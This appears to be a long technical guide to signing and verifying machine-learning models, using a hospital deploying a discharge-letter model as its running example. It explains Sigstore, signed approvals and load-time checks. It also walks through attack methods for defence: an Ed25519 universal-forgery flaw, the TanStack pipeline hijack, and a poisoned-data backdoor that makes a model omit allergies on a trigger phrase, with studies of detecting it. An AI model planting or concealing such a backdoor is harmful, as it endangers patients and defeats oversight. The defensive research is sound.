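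The hospital should not remove the old key as soon as the new one works. Version 3 is still signed with the old key, so without that key the server would reject it at the next restart. Before removing the old key, staff should list the models that depend on it and deal with each one.

Models with timestamps need no new signature if the hospital's software checks timestamps and still has the roots it needs. For the others, the easiest remedy is to add a timestamp before the certificate expires. The publisher can also sign them again with the new key, but it must first check the files against the old signature or a trusted archive copy. Otherwise it might put a valid signature on weights that someone had altered in storage.

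Signing again requires rehashing the whole model, but users need only the new signature file. The model's digests stay the same, so an approval the hospital recorded by digest still applies.

After switching to the new key, the publisher should destroy the old private key and any backups. Users need only the public key to check old signatures, and an unused token is still worth stealing, especially if it contains a bare key that never expires.

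## Signing with ten-minute certificates

With Sigstore, the publisher's software makes a new key for each signing and throws it away within minutes, so the publisher has no long-term key to guard, renew and eventually destroy. Users get a signature tied to a login identity, such as an email address, and a public record of the time of signing.

### From login to signature

The login uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". The identity provider (the company that checks the password) issues a token, which is a short signed statement of who has logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts tokens from a limited set of providers.

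Suppose the publisher's release manager signs version 3 at 14:00 on 1 June 2026, logged in as release@publisher.example. Sigstore divides the process into five steps:

1. The manager logs in, and the signing software receives an OIDC token.
2. The software generates a new key pair.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, which issues an X.509 certificate, valid for about ten minutes, linking that key to the email address. Fulcio also publishes the certificate in a log of certificates.
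4. The software signs the model's manifest. It can then delete the private key.
5. It sends the signature to Rekor, a second public log, which records the time and publishes an entry.

The time can also come from a timestamp authority, as in the client design that Sigstore's *Spec* describes.

Automated build services such as GitHub Actions issue OIDC tokens to the jobs they run, so a job can sign without a person present. The certificate then names a workflow (a file of build instructions in a particular repository) instead of a person. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every training pipeline sign its models this way.

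A model hub can handle the whole signing procedure. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub Kaggle acted as the identity provider. Authors uploaded their models as usual, and Kaggle obtained a certificate in the uploader's name, signed the files and displayed the result of the signature check. Authors had no extra work to do, but an attacker who controlled Kaggle's systems could have signed altered weights in any author's name.

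Sigstore's *Security Model* for Fulcio treats a valid token as sufficient proof that the signer owns the email address. Unlike a public CA, Fulcio does not check a publisher's legal identity. A Sigstore certificate therefore shows that the signer controlled an account at a certain time, and the hospital has to find out which account belongs to the publisher.

### What a verifier checks

The hospital may verify version 3 years after its certificate expired. Its software checks the manifest, the signature and the time of signing as it would with an ordinary certificate, except that the time may come from Rekor and has to fall within the certificate's ten minutes. Sigstore adds three checks:

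1. The certificate leads to Fulcio's root and appears in the certificate log.
2. The certificate contains the expected identity and the expected identity provider.
3. The Rekor entry has the same digest, public key and signature as the model being checked.

The comparison with the Rekor entry is easy to overlook because Rekor's own signature already shows that the entry is genuine. Before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing software containers, could accept an entry that didn't match. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*, an attacker who had stolen a signer's identity or key could attach an entry for something else, and the forged signature would verify without appearing in the log.

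To check the certificate, the hospital needs a genuine copy of Fulcio's root certificate. Sigstore's *Overview* explains that clients receive it, along with Rekor's public key, through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing files securely. TUF gives its keys different powers. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the root keys stay offline and that several holders must sign together to change which keys clients trust. Five people signed Sigstore's trust root in 2021. The one key that has to be online can only be used to confirm that the current information is still fresh, so a thief who stole it could not send the hospital a false Fulcio root.

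The identity check needs both the email address in the certificate and the provider that confirmed it, because the address is only as reliable as the provider. If the hospital checked only for release@publisher.example, it would accept a certificate obtained through any provider on Fulcio's list, including one that an attacker had broken into. If it checked only for the provider, anyone with an account there could sign as the publisher. The `verify` command of the model-signing package therefore takes both an `--identity` and an `--identity_provider`.

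Even the right pair of names can identify the wrong signer if someone else takes over one of them. npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, lets maintainers authorise a GitHub repository to publish releases without a stored password. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reported that anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name could publish to the packages that still trusted it. GitHub said it had shipped fixes. If a model publisher signs from a GitHub workflow and later renames its account, someone could similarly claim the old name and sign as that publisher. Fulcio's certificates for these workflows also contain numeric identifiers for the repository and its owner. These do not transfer with the name, but they help only if the verifier checks them.

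### How a log proves that it contains an entry

Rekor would be of little use as evidence if its operator could quietly add, change or delete old entries. It therefore stores them in a hash tree, the structure that Sentry uses to hash weights. Take a log with four entries, e₁ to e₄, of which e₃ records the signature on version 3:

```
h1 = H(e1)    h2 = H(e2)    h3 = H(e3)    h4 = H(e4)
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)            h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
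root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

Rekor signs the root. To prove that e₃ is in the log, it supplies just two digests, h4 and h12. The hospital's software already has e₃, so it can compute h3, combine that with h4 to get h34, and combine h12 with h34 to get the root. If the result equals the root that Rekor signed, the entry is in the log. For an entry that was not there, Rekor would have to find digests that happened to lead to the same root, which a secure hash function makes infeasible. (Real logs also hash entries and pairs with different prefixes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.)

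Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30. According to Evertrust, a company that sells certificate-management software, Rekor returns the proof when the publisher signs. The publisher can store it in the signature file, and the hospital can check it without contacting Rekor.

A similar calculation shows that the log's existing entries have not changed as new ones were added. If four more entries arrive, the new root is H(root ‖ h5678), where h5678 is the digest at the top of the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can combine it with h5678 and compare the result with the new root. If Rekor's operator had altered e₂, the result would not match the new root.

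A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the hospital and the other to the publisher. Each version would pass every test on its own, so the only way to detect the deception would be to compare the signed roots.

The hash tree fixes the order of entries, but their times come from Rekor's own clock. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Rekor's operator could forge a time fairly easily over a short period, but not over a long one. Rekor signs its times together with the state of the tree, which leaves evidence if the clock later changes. A publisher that doesn't want to rely on Rekor's clock alone can add a timestamp from an independent authority.

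### Watching for misuse

If an attacker takes over the account release@publisher.example and signs a doctored "version 3.1", Fulcio issues a real certificate, Rekor logs the signature, and all of the hospital's checks pass. The log entry is public, but to outsiders it looks like any other release. Only the publisher knows that it signed nothing that day. It can discover the theft within minutes if it runs software that searches the logs for its identity and sends an alert at each use. A publisher that never checks the logs may learn of the theft from a customer.

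Sigstore's *Threat Model* leaves this work to users. It advises them to monitor the use of their identities, audit the logs for consistency, and turn on two-factor authentication for the accounts they sign with. An insider who can use the company's login can still sign whatever they like, but this leaves a public record. Sigstore's announcement of model signing therefore overstates the protection when it says that monitoring means a rogue insider "cannot" release models as if the company had signed them.

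Monitoring also protects against mistakes by Fulcio and the identity providers. Sigstore requires Fulcio to publish every certificate in the log and clients to reject any certificate missing from it. If an attacker tricked Fulcio into issuing a certificate in the publisher's name, clients would reject it unless it was in the log, where the publisher could see it.

Cleaning up after a theft is harder than detecting it. Nobody can remove an entry from Rekor, even an illegitimate one, according to the abstract of a 2025 session at KubeCon, a cloud-software conference. Most people whose accounts are compromised want to keep using their name, so their own signatures and the thief's end up under the same identity. Sigstore designed Fulcio to avoid the need for revocation by issuing certificates that expire before anyone could usefully revoke them. Expiry stops new signatures but leaves the signature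 on the doctored version 3.1 valid, because the attacker made it within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The publisher therefore has to tell users which digests or dates to reject.

### Unreleased models and private logs

A public log can reveal information about models that a company has signed but not announced. Each entry gives the signer's identity and the time, and a workflow identity includes the name of a repository, which may be the codename of an unreleased product. A competitor could also notice that a team had begun signing every day after months of signing nothing. Someone with a leaked model and its signature file could use the log to confirm that the leak was genuine. An employee who signs with a work email address leaves that address in the log permanently. The entries contain no weights, and nobody can reconstruct a model from its digest.

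The usual answer is for the organisation to run private copies of Fulcio and Rekor. The publisher could sign internal versions there and use the public service only for the release, which fits CoSAI's advice to sign early and again at publication. Improving, a software consultancy, gives other reasons for connecting Fulcio to a company's own login system. GitHub's tokens cover automated builds but not people who sign on their own computers, and an auditor may ask for every signature made by a current employee, which the company can't reliably compile from GitHub's membership lists.

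A private log is weaker evidence than a public one because outsiders can't monitor it, and the administrators who run the signing service may also control the only record of its use. The organisation could reduce this risk by regularly sending the log's signed root to an outside party, without revealing anything about individual entries.

Docker's *CVE-2026-24122* describes how Cosign accepted signatures dated after the issuing CA's certificate had expired, as long as the signer's own certificate was still valid. The flaw did not affect the public service, but it might have put private installations at risk if their CA's certificate expired before the certificates it had issued.

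### The Ed25519 flaw of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Sigstore's maintainers published advisory GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, about a flaw that defeated the ten-minute limit. An attacker who stole one login token could keep making valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard, the software-security company that found the flaw, explained it the same day in *No, not RSA-2048*.

The flaw concerned keys for Ed25519, one of the signature algorithms that Fulcio accepts. Ed25519 works with points on an elliptic curve. Two points can be added to give a third, and k·P means the point P added to itself k times. Everyone uses the same base point B. The private key is a number a, and the public key is the point A = a·B. To sign a message m, the signer's software picks a secret one-time number r and computes

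```
R = r·B
k = H(R, A, m)
S = r + k·a
```

where S is reduced modulo the order of B. The signature consists of R and S and takes up 64 bytes. The verifier recomputes k from the message and tests whether

S·B = R + k·A

This equation holds for a correctly generated signature because S·B = (r + k·a)·B = r·B + k·(a·B) = R + k·A. The message enters the equation only through k. If someone alters the message, k changes and the two sides are no longer equal.

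The curve also has an identity point O, which behaves like zero in ordinary addition. Adding O to any point leaves that point unchanged, and k·O = O for every k. Sigstore accepted O as a public key. With A = O, the test becomes

S·B = R + k·O = R

and the message has dropped out. An attacker can choose S = 1 and R = B, which satisfies the equation because 1·B = B. That one signature is then valid for every message, and making it requires no private key. RustSec's *Ed25519 identity public keys permit universal signature forgery*, an advisory about the same mistake in an unrelated Rust library called dcrypt-sign, gives exactly this signature.

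Proper key generation never produces O as a public key, so software can safely reject it. The repaired version of dcrypt-sign also rejects the curve's other points of small order, which give O when added to themselves a few times. If the public key A is a point of order 8, k·A equals O whenever k is a multiple of 8. A fixed signature would then pass for about one message in eight, and an attacker could make harmless changes to a file until the signature passed.

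Accepting O did little damage during the ten minutes themselves, since a thief with a valid token could have signed anything in that time with an ordinary key. The lasting harm came from the way Sigstore handled trusted timestamps. A timestamp token covers the digest of the signature, H(s), and contains nothing about the model. Normally that is enough, because a signature fits only one message. A signature that fits every message needs only one timestamp. An attack could therefore run as follows:

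1. The attacker steals one OIDC token for the publisher's identity.
2. The attacker sends Fulcio the token with O as the public key. A request for proof that the applicant holds the private key is no obstacle, because the fixed signature passes as an answer to any challenge.
3. Before the certificate expires, the attacker has a timestamp authority date the fixed signature.
4. A year later, the attacker attaches the same certificate, signature and timestamp to a doctored model.

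The hospital's software would find a valid signature, the right identity and provider, and a time within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The publisher was at risk even if it did not use Ed25519, because the attacker chose the key type. A time from the model's own Rekor entry should not have had this weakness, because the entry includes the artifact's digest, so an old entry would not match a new model.

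Chainguard found the problem with an automated scanner that uses AI models to attack running software inside isolated virtual machines. The scanner reproduces each finding in a fresh machine, and an engineer reviews it. Chainguard argues that neither the treatment of O nor the timestamp design was broken on its own, so tools that examine one code repository at a time would miss the combination.

Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day for its verifiers in Go (including Cosign and sigstore-go), Rust (sigstore-rust) and Python (sigstore-python). The model-signing package relies on sigstore-python, so the hospital has to update that library even if it uses Sigstore only for models. The hospital should treat any version of these clients released before 22 November as vulnerable. Repairing Fulcio alone would not be enough, because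 an attacker could still use a certificate issued before the repair against an old client.

Sigstore makes past attacks easier to look for because Fulcio has to log every certificate. An attacker who used the flaw against the public service should have left a certificate in the log with O as its public key. A similar search followed the discovery in 2022 that some versions of Java accepted an all-zero "psychic signature" for any message. Chainguard's *Is Sigstore susceptible to psychic signatures?* reported that Rekor rejected such signatures and that a search of its data found none. Organisations with private installations have to search their own logs.

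Private operators can also limit which algorithms Fulcio and Rekor accept, using a setting described in Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). A Fulcio installation that excluded Ed25519 would have refused the attacker's key. But the setting does not test individual keys, so it would not have protected an installation restricted to Ed25519, an example Trail of Bits gives.

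### A login in place of a key

For most publishers, Sigstore removes the most likely disaster, a stolen signing key. An intruder who breaks into the publisher's computers in July will not find the key that signed version 3 in June, and a copy of that key would be useless because its certificate has expired. The developer who wrote Python's plan to drop its older PGP signatures made a similar case in a post excerpted by PyCoder's Weekly. Volunteers no longer have to protect keys for years. That work passes to professional teams at Fulcio and at login companies, which the project already trusts with its GitHub accounts.

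The publisher depends on those teams in return. An identity provider can issue a token in the name of any of its users, and so can anyone who breaks into it. Fulcio must also check tokens against the provider's real keys. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-49478*, Fulcio versions up to 1.8.5 let a malicious or compromised provider substitute false keys, which Fulcio stored. Version 1.8.6 fixed this. If a workflow signs automatically, anyone who can change the workflow can obtain a genuine signature without stealing a token.

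Many projects also rely on the same service. Since version 3.14, Python has signed its releases only with Sigstore, according to the project's page *Sigstore Information*. If Fulcio were offline on release day, a publisher that signs only with Sigstore would have to wait or ship unsigned files, though users could still verify older signatures from their stored proofs. The publisher could avoid this by keeping a conventional key in reserve, but would then have a long-lived key to protect again.

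A small team that would otherwise keep a bare key on a laptop gains the most from Sigstore. A large company with hardware security modules and staff to run them gains less and has more reason to worry about outside providers. Both have to monitor their identities, and both depend on users to check signatures. Experience with ordinary software suggests that signatures often go unchecked. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, simulated compromised repositories for 25 popular package managers, the tools that download and install software libraries. Signatures were common, but only two of the tools verified the integrity of every package they downloaded.

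## Recording that a model was approved

A publisher's signature shows where a model came from, but approval is a separate claim that the organisation deploying the model must sign with its own key.

If the hospital records its approvals in a spreadsheet or meeting minutes, the record will usually identify a model by name and version number. Someone could replace the files called "version 3" and the record would still appear to cover them. A signed approval applies only to files with the approved digest, and a server's software can check it before loading the model.

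### An approval for version 3

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for preventing tampering with software between its source code and its users. It includes a ready-made format for approval decisions, called a verification summary. This in-toto statement records who checked an artifact, when, against which policy, on what evidence, and whether it passed.

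The standard fields don't include the approved use or an expiry date. SLSA allows signers to add fields, but under its rules verifying software ignores any field it doesn't recognise. A general-purpose tool would therefore ignore an added expiry date and accept the approval after that date. The hospital would do better to define its own predicate type, which a general-purpose tool would not treat as an ordinary verification summary.

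The approval might look like this, with invented digests and with plain names in place of the full identifiers:

```
subject
  name                 discharge-letter model, version 3
  digest               b71e
predicateType          hospital model approval, version 1
predicate
  verifier             clinical AI safety group
  timeVerified         15 June 2026
  policy               model approval policy, digest 90ad
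  inputAttestations    publisher's signature, digest 4f02
                       test results, digest c6d8
  verificationResult   PASSED
  approvedUse          drafting discharge letters for a doctor to check
  validUntil           15 June 2027
```

The hospital added the last two fields, and the rest of the predicate follows SLSA's format. The subject's digest, b71e, is the root hash of the whole model, so the approval covers the configuration as well as the weights. The policy and the evidence also have digests, so if someone rewrites the policy in 2027, an auditor can still tell which text the safety group applied.

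The test results are also a signed statement. in-toto has a predicate for them, with fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. The configuration matters for a language model because the same weights may do well with one set of standing instructions and badly with another. Those instructions are often part of the application, not the model artifact, so the model's digest doesn't cover them. The hospital should record the instructions it tested and repeat the tests if it changes them.

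A server can check the digest, the signature and the expiry date, but it can't easily check what the model is being used for. If the billing department starts sending its own questions to the same endpoint, the approval remains valid. The hospital has to enforce the limit on use by controlling who may access the endpoint.

When the approval expires, the safety group has to review the model again and sign a new statement, or let the server refuse the model. The digest stays the same if the files haven't changed. Staff need a reminder some weeks ahead, or they may first learn that an approval has lapsed when a server won't restart at night. The hospital also needs a way to withdraw an approval early, since deleting one copy of a signed statement leaves any other copies valid.

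### Evidence about how a model was made

The safety group can base its decision on statements that other people have signed. These statements can all use the in-toto format, so the same tools can handle very different claims.

| Statement | Usual signer | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Publisher | The publisher signed exactly these files | How the publisher made them |
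| Build provenance | Build platform | Which system produced the files, from what source and with what settings | Whether the source was safe |
| AI bill of materials | Publisher | Which datasets, base models and libraries the publisher says it used | Whether the list is complete |
| Test result | Tester | How the model did on particular tests | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Approval | Organisation deploying the model | Who accepted the model, for what use and until when | Whether the decision was right |

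A software build turns source code into a program, and the equivalent for a model is a training or fine-tuning run. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels of assurance about this step. At Level 1, the publisher supplies a record of how it made the artifact. The record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, but it helps catch mistakes such as a build from the wrong version of the source. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which exposes later tampering. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to prevent user-written build steps from accessing its signing key.

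These levels apply to one artifact at a time. If a publisher downloaded a base model from a stranger and fine-tuned it on a Level 3 platform, the fine-tuned model would still qualify for Level 3. The hospital would have to check the base model separately.

An AI bill of materials helps here because it lists the base model, along with the training datasets and software libraries. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats for it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that files in SPDX version 2.3 are unsigned, so an attacker can change both an entry and its checksum. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes a similar problem with both formats. The publisher can fix this by putting the list in a signed in-toto statement.

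However, a signature can't ensure that the list is complete, because a publisher that trained on data it had no right to use can leave that dataset out. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own requirements to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. The comparison fits models less well than packaged software, because a build platform can record which dataset a training job opened without having any record of where the text in it came from.

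### Roles and maturity levels

CoSAI divides the people who handle these statements into producers, distributors and consumers. Producers make and sign models. Distributors, such as model hubs, store the files and pass them on. They can also check the producer's claims and add their own signed claims. Consumers decide whose claims to accept. The hospital is a consumer, but if it fine-tunes version 3 on its own letters, it also becomes a producer and should sign the result.

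CoSAI wants consumers to write a deployment policy and apply it in a set order. The hospital's software first checks whether the policy accepts the signer, then whether the files match the signature, and then whether the other claims meet the policy's conditions. A policy can also contain rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files. If a signer turns out to have made a false claim, the consumer can stop accepting that signer's statements.

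The coalition also defines three maturity levels, which are separate from SLSA's:

1. Producers sign the model's files, linking the bytes to an identity.
2. Signatures also link each model to the models and other components it came from.
3. Detailed signed statements cover the model's development and properties, and software applies policies to them automatically.

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which meets the first level. The hospital's approval belongs to the third level, but the hospital doesn't have to wait for the model's publisher to reach that level. It can approve a digest even if the only outside evidence is a basic signature.

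Suppliers will be at different levels for years, and CoSAI recommends that advanced systems "gracefully degrade" when a partner offers only a basic signature. However, if the hospital accepts any model that arrives without provenance, an attacker who can't forge the provenance can delete it instead. The policy should therefore list the statements each publisher normally supplies, and the hospital's software should reject a model if one of them is missing.

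### Combining approvals with OMS signatures

Statements about a model accumulate as it moves between organisations. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, on the OMS project's issue tracker, ralphbean describes a model passing from its producer through a public hub to a company. The company's security team verifies the existing statements, adds its own signature and a verification summary, and copies the model to an internal registry. A quality team then runs its own tests and signs the results. Before the model goes into service, software in the production environment checks for statements from both teams.

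The publisher's signature could cover all the other statements as well as the model's files, so that nobody could remove a statement unnoticed. But if the statements share one file, adding another, such as the hospital's approval, changes that file's digest and invalidates the publisher's signature.

ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, therefore proposes that each statement have an independent signature and that the OMS signature cover none of the others. Consumers would protect themselves against deletions by requiring particular statements from particular signers.

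This works well for statements that a consumer expects. If someone deletes the quality team's passing result, the production software rejects the model. It doesn't solve Maruseac's worry that someone could delete an unfavourable result, because no policy can require a report that nobody knew would exist. Listing the evidence by digest in the approval partly helps, because it shows what the safety group had seen when it decided. For later findings, the hospital would have to ask outside testers directly or consult a record that others can't edit.

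### When the signer is compromised

A signed statement is only as reliable as the person or system that signs it. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. The files had valid provenance showing the correct repository and the correct release workflow. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers did it:

1. They proposed a change to the project's code from their own copy of it. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
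2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that the release workflow would later reuse.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code copied its OIDC login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages.

Sigstore issued a genuine certificate because the token was genuine. A check for the expected repository and workflow would have passed, since the attackers were working inside the real pipeline. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral. Both workflow runs that published malicious files had failed, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

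In *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, Mascellino (2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) attributes the weakness to using the workflow's identity as the publishing credential. Training pipelines that sign models automatically, as Sigstore recommends, have the same weakness, which both insiders and intruders can exploit.

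#### Separate keys for building and approving

The hospital can limit the damage by giving its approval group a key that no build system can use. Attackers who hijacked the publisher's pipeline could still sign a convincing version 3.1, but the hospital's servers would refuse it because its digest would have no approval.

The servers also have to check that each kind of statement was signed with a key trusted for that kind. If they accepted any trusted key for any purpose, a hijacked pipeline could sign its own approval. For verification summaries, SLSA similarly requires software to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, so a summary signed with GitHub's key is rejected if it names Google's deployment service as the verifier.

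Separate keys add little protection if the pipeline automatically requests approval whenever the tests pass. An attacker who controls the pipeline may be able to fake the test results, and the approval service would then sign a bad model with the right key.

#### Two-person and threshold signing

The hospital can also require more than one person to approve a model. Under a two-of-three rule, three people have keys and the server accepts an approval with valid signatures from any two of them. Neither a thief with one key nor a dishonest employee can approve a model alone, and approvals can continue when one keyholder is on holiday. Threshold cryptography achieves the same with a single public key. It splits the private key into three shares, and any two can together produce an ordinary signature, so the verifying software needs no changes.

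Software projects apply the same idea to source code. The highest level of SLSA's *Source* track requires two trusted people to review every change to protected branches, the versions of the code from which a project makes its releases. According to an older SLSA document, two-person review caught most but not all of the flawed changes that a researcher deliberately submitted to the Linux kernel.

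A model is harder to review than code because reviewers can't read its weights in the same way. They have to rely on test results, and both reviewers may rely on the same ones. A second signature therefore protects mainly against stolen keys and insiders acting alone, and much less against a fault that the tests missed.

#### Isolated builders

A platform that met SLSA's Level 3 would have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attackers could not have planted files in another build's cache or read the signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. GitHub users can reach Level 3 by building through a shared workflow that individual developers don't write. According to SLSA, this moves trust to whoever controls that workflow.

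Isolation between builds helps less if attackers control the build system. In the SolarWinds attack, attackers inserted malicious code into updates that the company then signed and distributed. About 18,000 organisations downloaded them, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026).

One remedy is to have two independent parties build the same source and compare the results. Nesbitt describes how a project can require this for verification with an in-toto layout. The layout is a signed plan that lists a pipeline's steps, who may perform each one, and how their inputs and outputs must match. An attacker would then have to compromise both builders in the same way. The method suits steps that always give the same output, such as converting a file to another format. Training is difficult to check this way because two runs on the same data often produce slightly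 different weights.

An isolated builder also does not protect against harmful input. If someone has poisoned the training data, the platform will still process it and sign an accurate record of the process.

### Backdoors in honestly signed models

Suppose someone slips examples into the publisher's training data that teach version 3 to omit a patient's allergies whenever the notes contain a certain phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The publisher signs the model without knowing about it. The provenance is accurate, and the bill of materials lists the poisoned dataset with the correct digest. None of the hospital's test notes contains the phrase, so the model passes, two members of the safety group sign the approval, and every check in the chain succeeds.

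Only an evaluation of the model itself could find the backdoor. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tested a method that doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. A script compares a fine-tuned model with its trusted original and produces a one-page list of the tokens (words or parts of words) that the fine-tuning affected most. A large language model reads this list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change, then judges whether it did anything else that affects security. The planted backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that sent its web requests to a different host.

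The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of about 2%. Backdoors are presumably rare, so most flagged models would probably be clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a hub that screened 10,000 models would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and raise about 220 false alarms.

The method flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many people use to distribute fine-tuned models. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host name. The same reviewer was then given the results of a test that needed little compute. The test ran both models on six example tasks and listed the words the fine-tuned one had become more likely to write. With that list, the reviewer found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

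These results are for one very small model, with 270 million parameters, and an attacker who did not try to evade the method. Bulut also assumes that the defender has a trusted original for comparison. The hospital has none, because the publisher supplied only version 3.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied defenders who have no trusted original, using about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. Three automated search methods never found the trigger. A fourth method tested some 24,000 candidate triggers and ranked them by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. It worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. The hospital would have to come up with the phrase on its own and know to look for missing allergies.

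The signed statements become useful again once somebody discovers the backdoor. If the publisher announces that a dataset was poisoned, the hospital can search its bills of materials for that dataset's digest, find every approved model that used it, and withdraw those approvals.

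## Checking the signature when a model is loaded

The hospital's approval of version 3 has an effect only if some program checks the model's files against it before the server uses them. That check can run at four points between the registry and GPU memory: when staff import the model, when the cluster accepts a request to run it, when a program downloads the weights, and when the serving program reads them. Each check can detect only changes made before it runs.

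### On import

Staff should verify the publisher's signature when they copy a release into the registry. Nobody is waiting for an answer then, so a slow check does little harm. After that, the hospital's servers don't depend on a public download site. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends keeping internal copies for sensitive systems and scanning the files before storing them.

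A check at import can't detect later changes to the registry's disks, and the server may fetch a different version from the one staff checked.

### At cluster admission

Suppose the hospital runs its model servers on Kubernetes. Kubernetes starts programs in containers from packaged files called images, and groups containers that work together into a pod. To start a model server, someone submits a description of its pod. Admission controllers inspect the description and can refuse it before the pod starts.

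This works well if the hospital has packaged the model itself as an image, because the pod's description can then identify the image by digest and the controller can check the signature on that digest. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) gives a working example for the admission controller Kyverno. Its rules require each model image to come from one internal registry, be identified by digest and carry the operator's signature. The image also needs a signed bill of materials that lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0 or MIT. The cluster refused a correctly signed model because its licence was GPL version 3. An automated test submits seven pods and checks that the cluster admits one and refuses the other six, each under the rule it breaks. The hospital could write a similar rule that requires a signed approval.

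The signature on an image covers the package, while the publisher's OMS signature covers the files inside. Whoever packages the model must therefore verify the OMS signature before signing the image.

Admission rules may also cover less of the cluster than staff expect. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, Sigstore's admission controller checks only namespaces (separate areas of a cluster, often one per team) that have opted in, unless an administrator reverses the default. The check also happens only once, at admission. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* describes a separate feature that keeps comparing the images of running pods with the policy, but it logs violations after the pod has started.

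If the weights are ordinary files in online storage, the pod's description contains only their address. The controller can approve the address, but the files arrive later.

### During the download

KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, normally fetches weights with a helper program called the storage initializer, which downloads the files into a temporary area and exits before the model server starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) argues that the storage initializer should check these files, because it is the only part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte.

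Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe and wrote one of the delivery methods in the comparison, measured the time from starting a pod to its first prediction. The test used a single cloud machine with 32 GB of memory, a disk that could transfer 125 MiB per second, and local copies of the registry and the online storage. The test models took up 2, 14 and 140 GB, the last being about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. They consisted of random data and a tiny working model, so the times don't include loading real weights onto a GPU. These are the median results for 140 GB:

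| Delivery method | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine | Can admission verify the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attached to the server as a read-only volume | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds | Yes |
| Image running in an extra container | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds | Yes |
| Download from online storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes | No |

Kubernetes keeps images on the machine after the first start, while the storage initializer downloads everything again each time. The first start takes longer with an image because the software writes the data to disk twice, once as a package and once unpacked. Kliukovkin has also proposed a method in which the storage initializer fetches the image. Admission can't verify those files either, because the download still happens after admission.

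The time that hashing adds to a download depends on when it happens. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140 GB download took 37 minutes without hashing, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, for a total of 57 minutes, because the model didn't fit in memory and had to be read from disk again. For a 14 GB download, hashing afterwards added only 7%. The OMS reference software hashes files already on disk, so it also needs this second pass, though a faster disk would shorten it. Kliukovkin didn't measure the signature check itself, which takes the same time for any size of model but may involve network requests.

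The second pass took about 20 minutes, so a server that starts in 11.7 seconds can't have hashed its weights again. If an administrator altered the copy stored on the machine, the next pod there could load it without warning.

Kliukovkin found that publishers had begun to sign models but that checks during delivery remained manual. His proposal to KServe's developers, still under review when the paper appeared, would let staff specify an expected digest, an accepted signer, or both. In "enforce" mode, the server would not start if the check failed for any reason, including a missing signature file or a crash in the checking program. An attacker who deleted the signature could therefore only keep the server from starting, a tradeoff Kliukovkin accepts. A "warn" mode would start the server anyway and report the problem. He regards it as a temporary aid for organisations still adding signatures,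 not a security control.

### Sigstore's model-validation operator

Hospitals that don't want to wait for KServe can add a check to Kubernetes themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on called the model-validation operator, which works in four steps:

1. Staff record where the model and its signature are, and whose signature to accept. For a Sigstore signature, they enter the signer's exact identity and login provider.
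2. They put a label on every pod that uses the model.
3. When someone creates a labelled pod, the operator adds an init container, which has to finish before the main program can start.
4. The init container verifies the OMS signature. If verification fails, the model server doesn't start.

A pod without the label starts unchecked, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller*, the project's later documentation, states that settings on an individual pod override the central policy. Anyone who can create a pod can therefore make the operator accept unsigned files or skip the chat template. The hospital could prevent both problems with an admission rule that rejects model-server pods that lack the label or contain such overrides.

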